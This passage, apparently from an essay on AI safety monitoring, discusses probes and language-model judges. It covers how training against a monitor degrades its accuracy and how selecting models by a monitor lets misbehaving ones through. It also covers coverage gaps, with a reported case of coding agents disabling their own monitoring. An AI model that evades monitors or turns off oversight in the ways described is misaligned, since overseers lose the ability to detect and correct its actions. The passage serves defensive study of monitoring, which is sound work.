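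Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools the "most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, one of the researchers in Wong's study, argues that studying how developers could use a model's internals in training is reasonable. These positions are compatible in practice if a developer trains with one probe and keeps another monitor to check the result.

A monitor left out of training may still lose accuracy. When Wong and colleagues trained the model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. They suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented this. Until someone shows that, developers should check the model with a monitor that has as little as possible in common with the one used in the reward.

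A developer can also bring a monitor back into training by using it to choose which models to keep, even if no reward depends on it. Suppose a monitor misses one in 20 misbehaving models, and the developer discards each model it flags and trains another. If every version misbehaves and the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass, and the developer would then keep a misbehaving model.

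Mistakes in training can have the same effect. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists, among the problems in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the models' chain of thought was considerably exposed to grading. Running a probe during training is safe in this respect only if its scores don't affect the reward or the choice of examples or models.

### Gaps in coverage

Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic has also failed because of gaps in coverage, which more accurate probes would not fix. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI's agents launched workloads with monitoring turned off, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap at Anthropic.

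If a probe covers 80% of an agent's work and detects 90% of the harmful actions there, it catches 72% of all harmful actions, assuming they are spread evenly. A perfect probe with the same coverage would catch 80%. Both figures would be lower if harmful actions were more common in the uncovered work, which is possible when agents can decide whether a workload has a monitor.

OpenAI has told the automated reviewer of its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to terminate workloads that fall short. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier could be as effective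 as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end.
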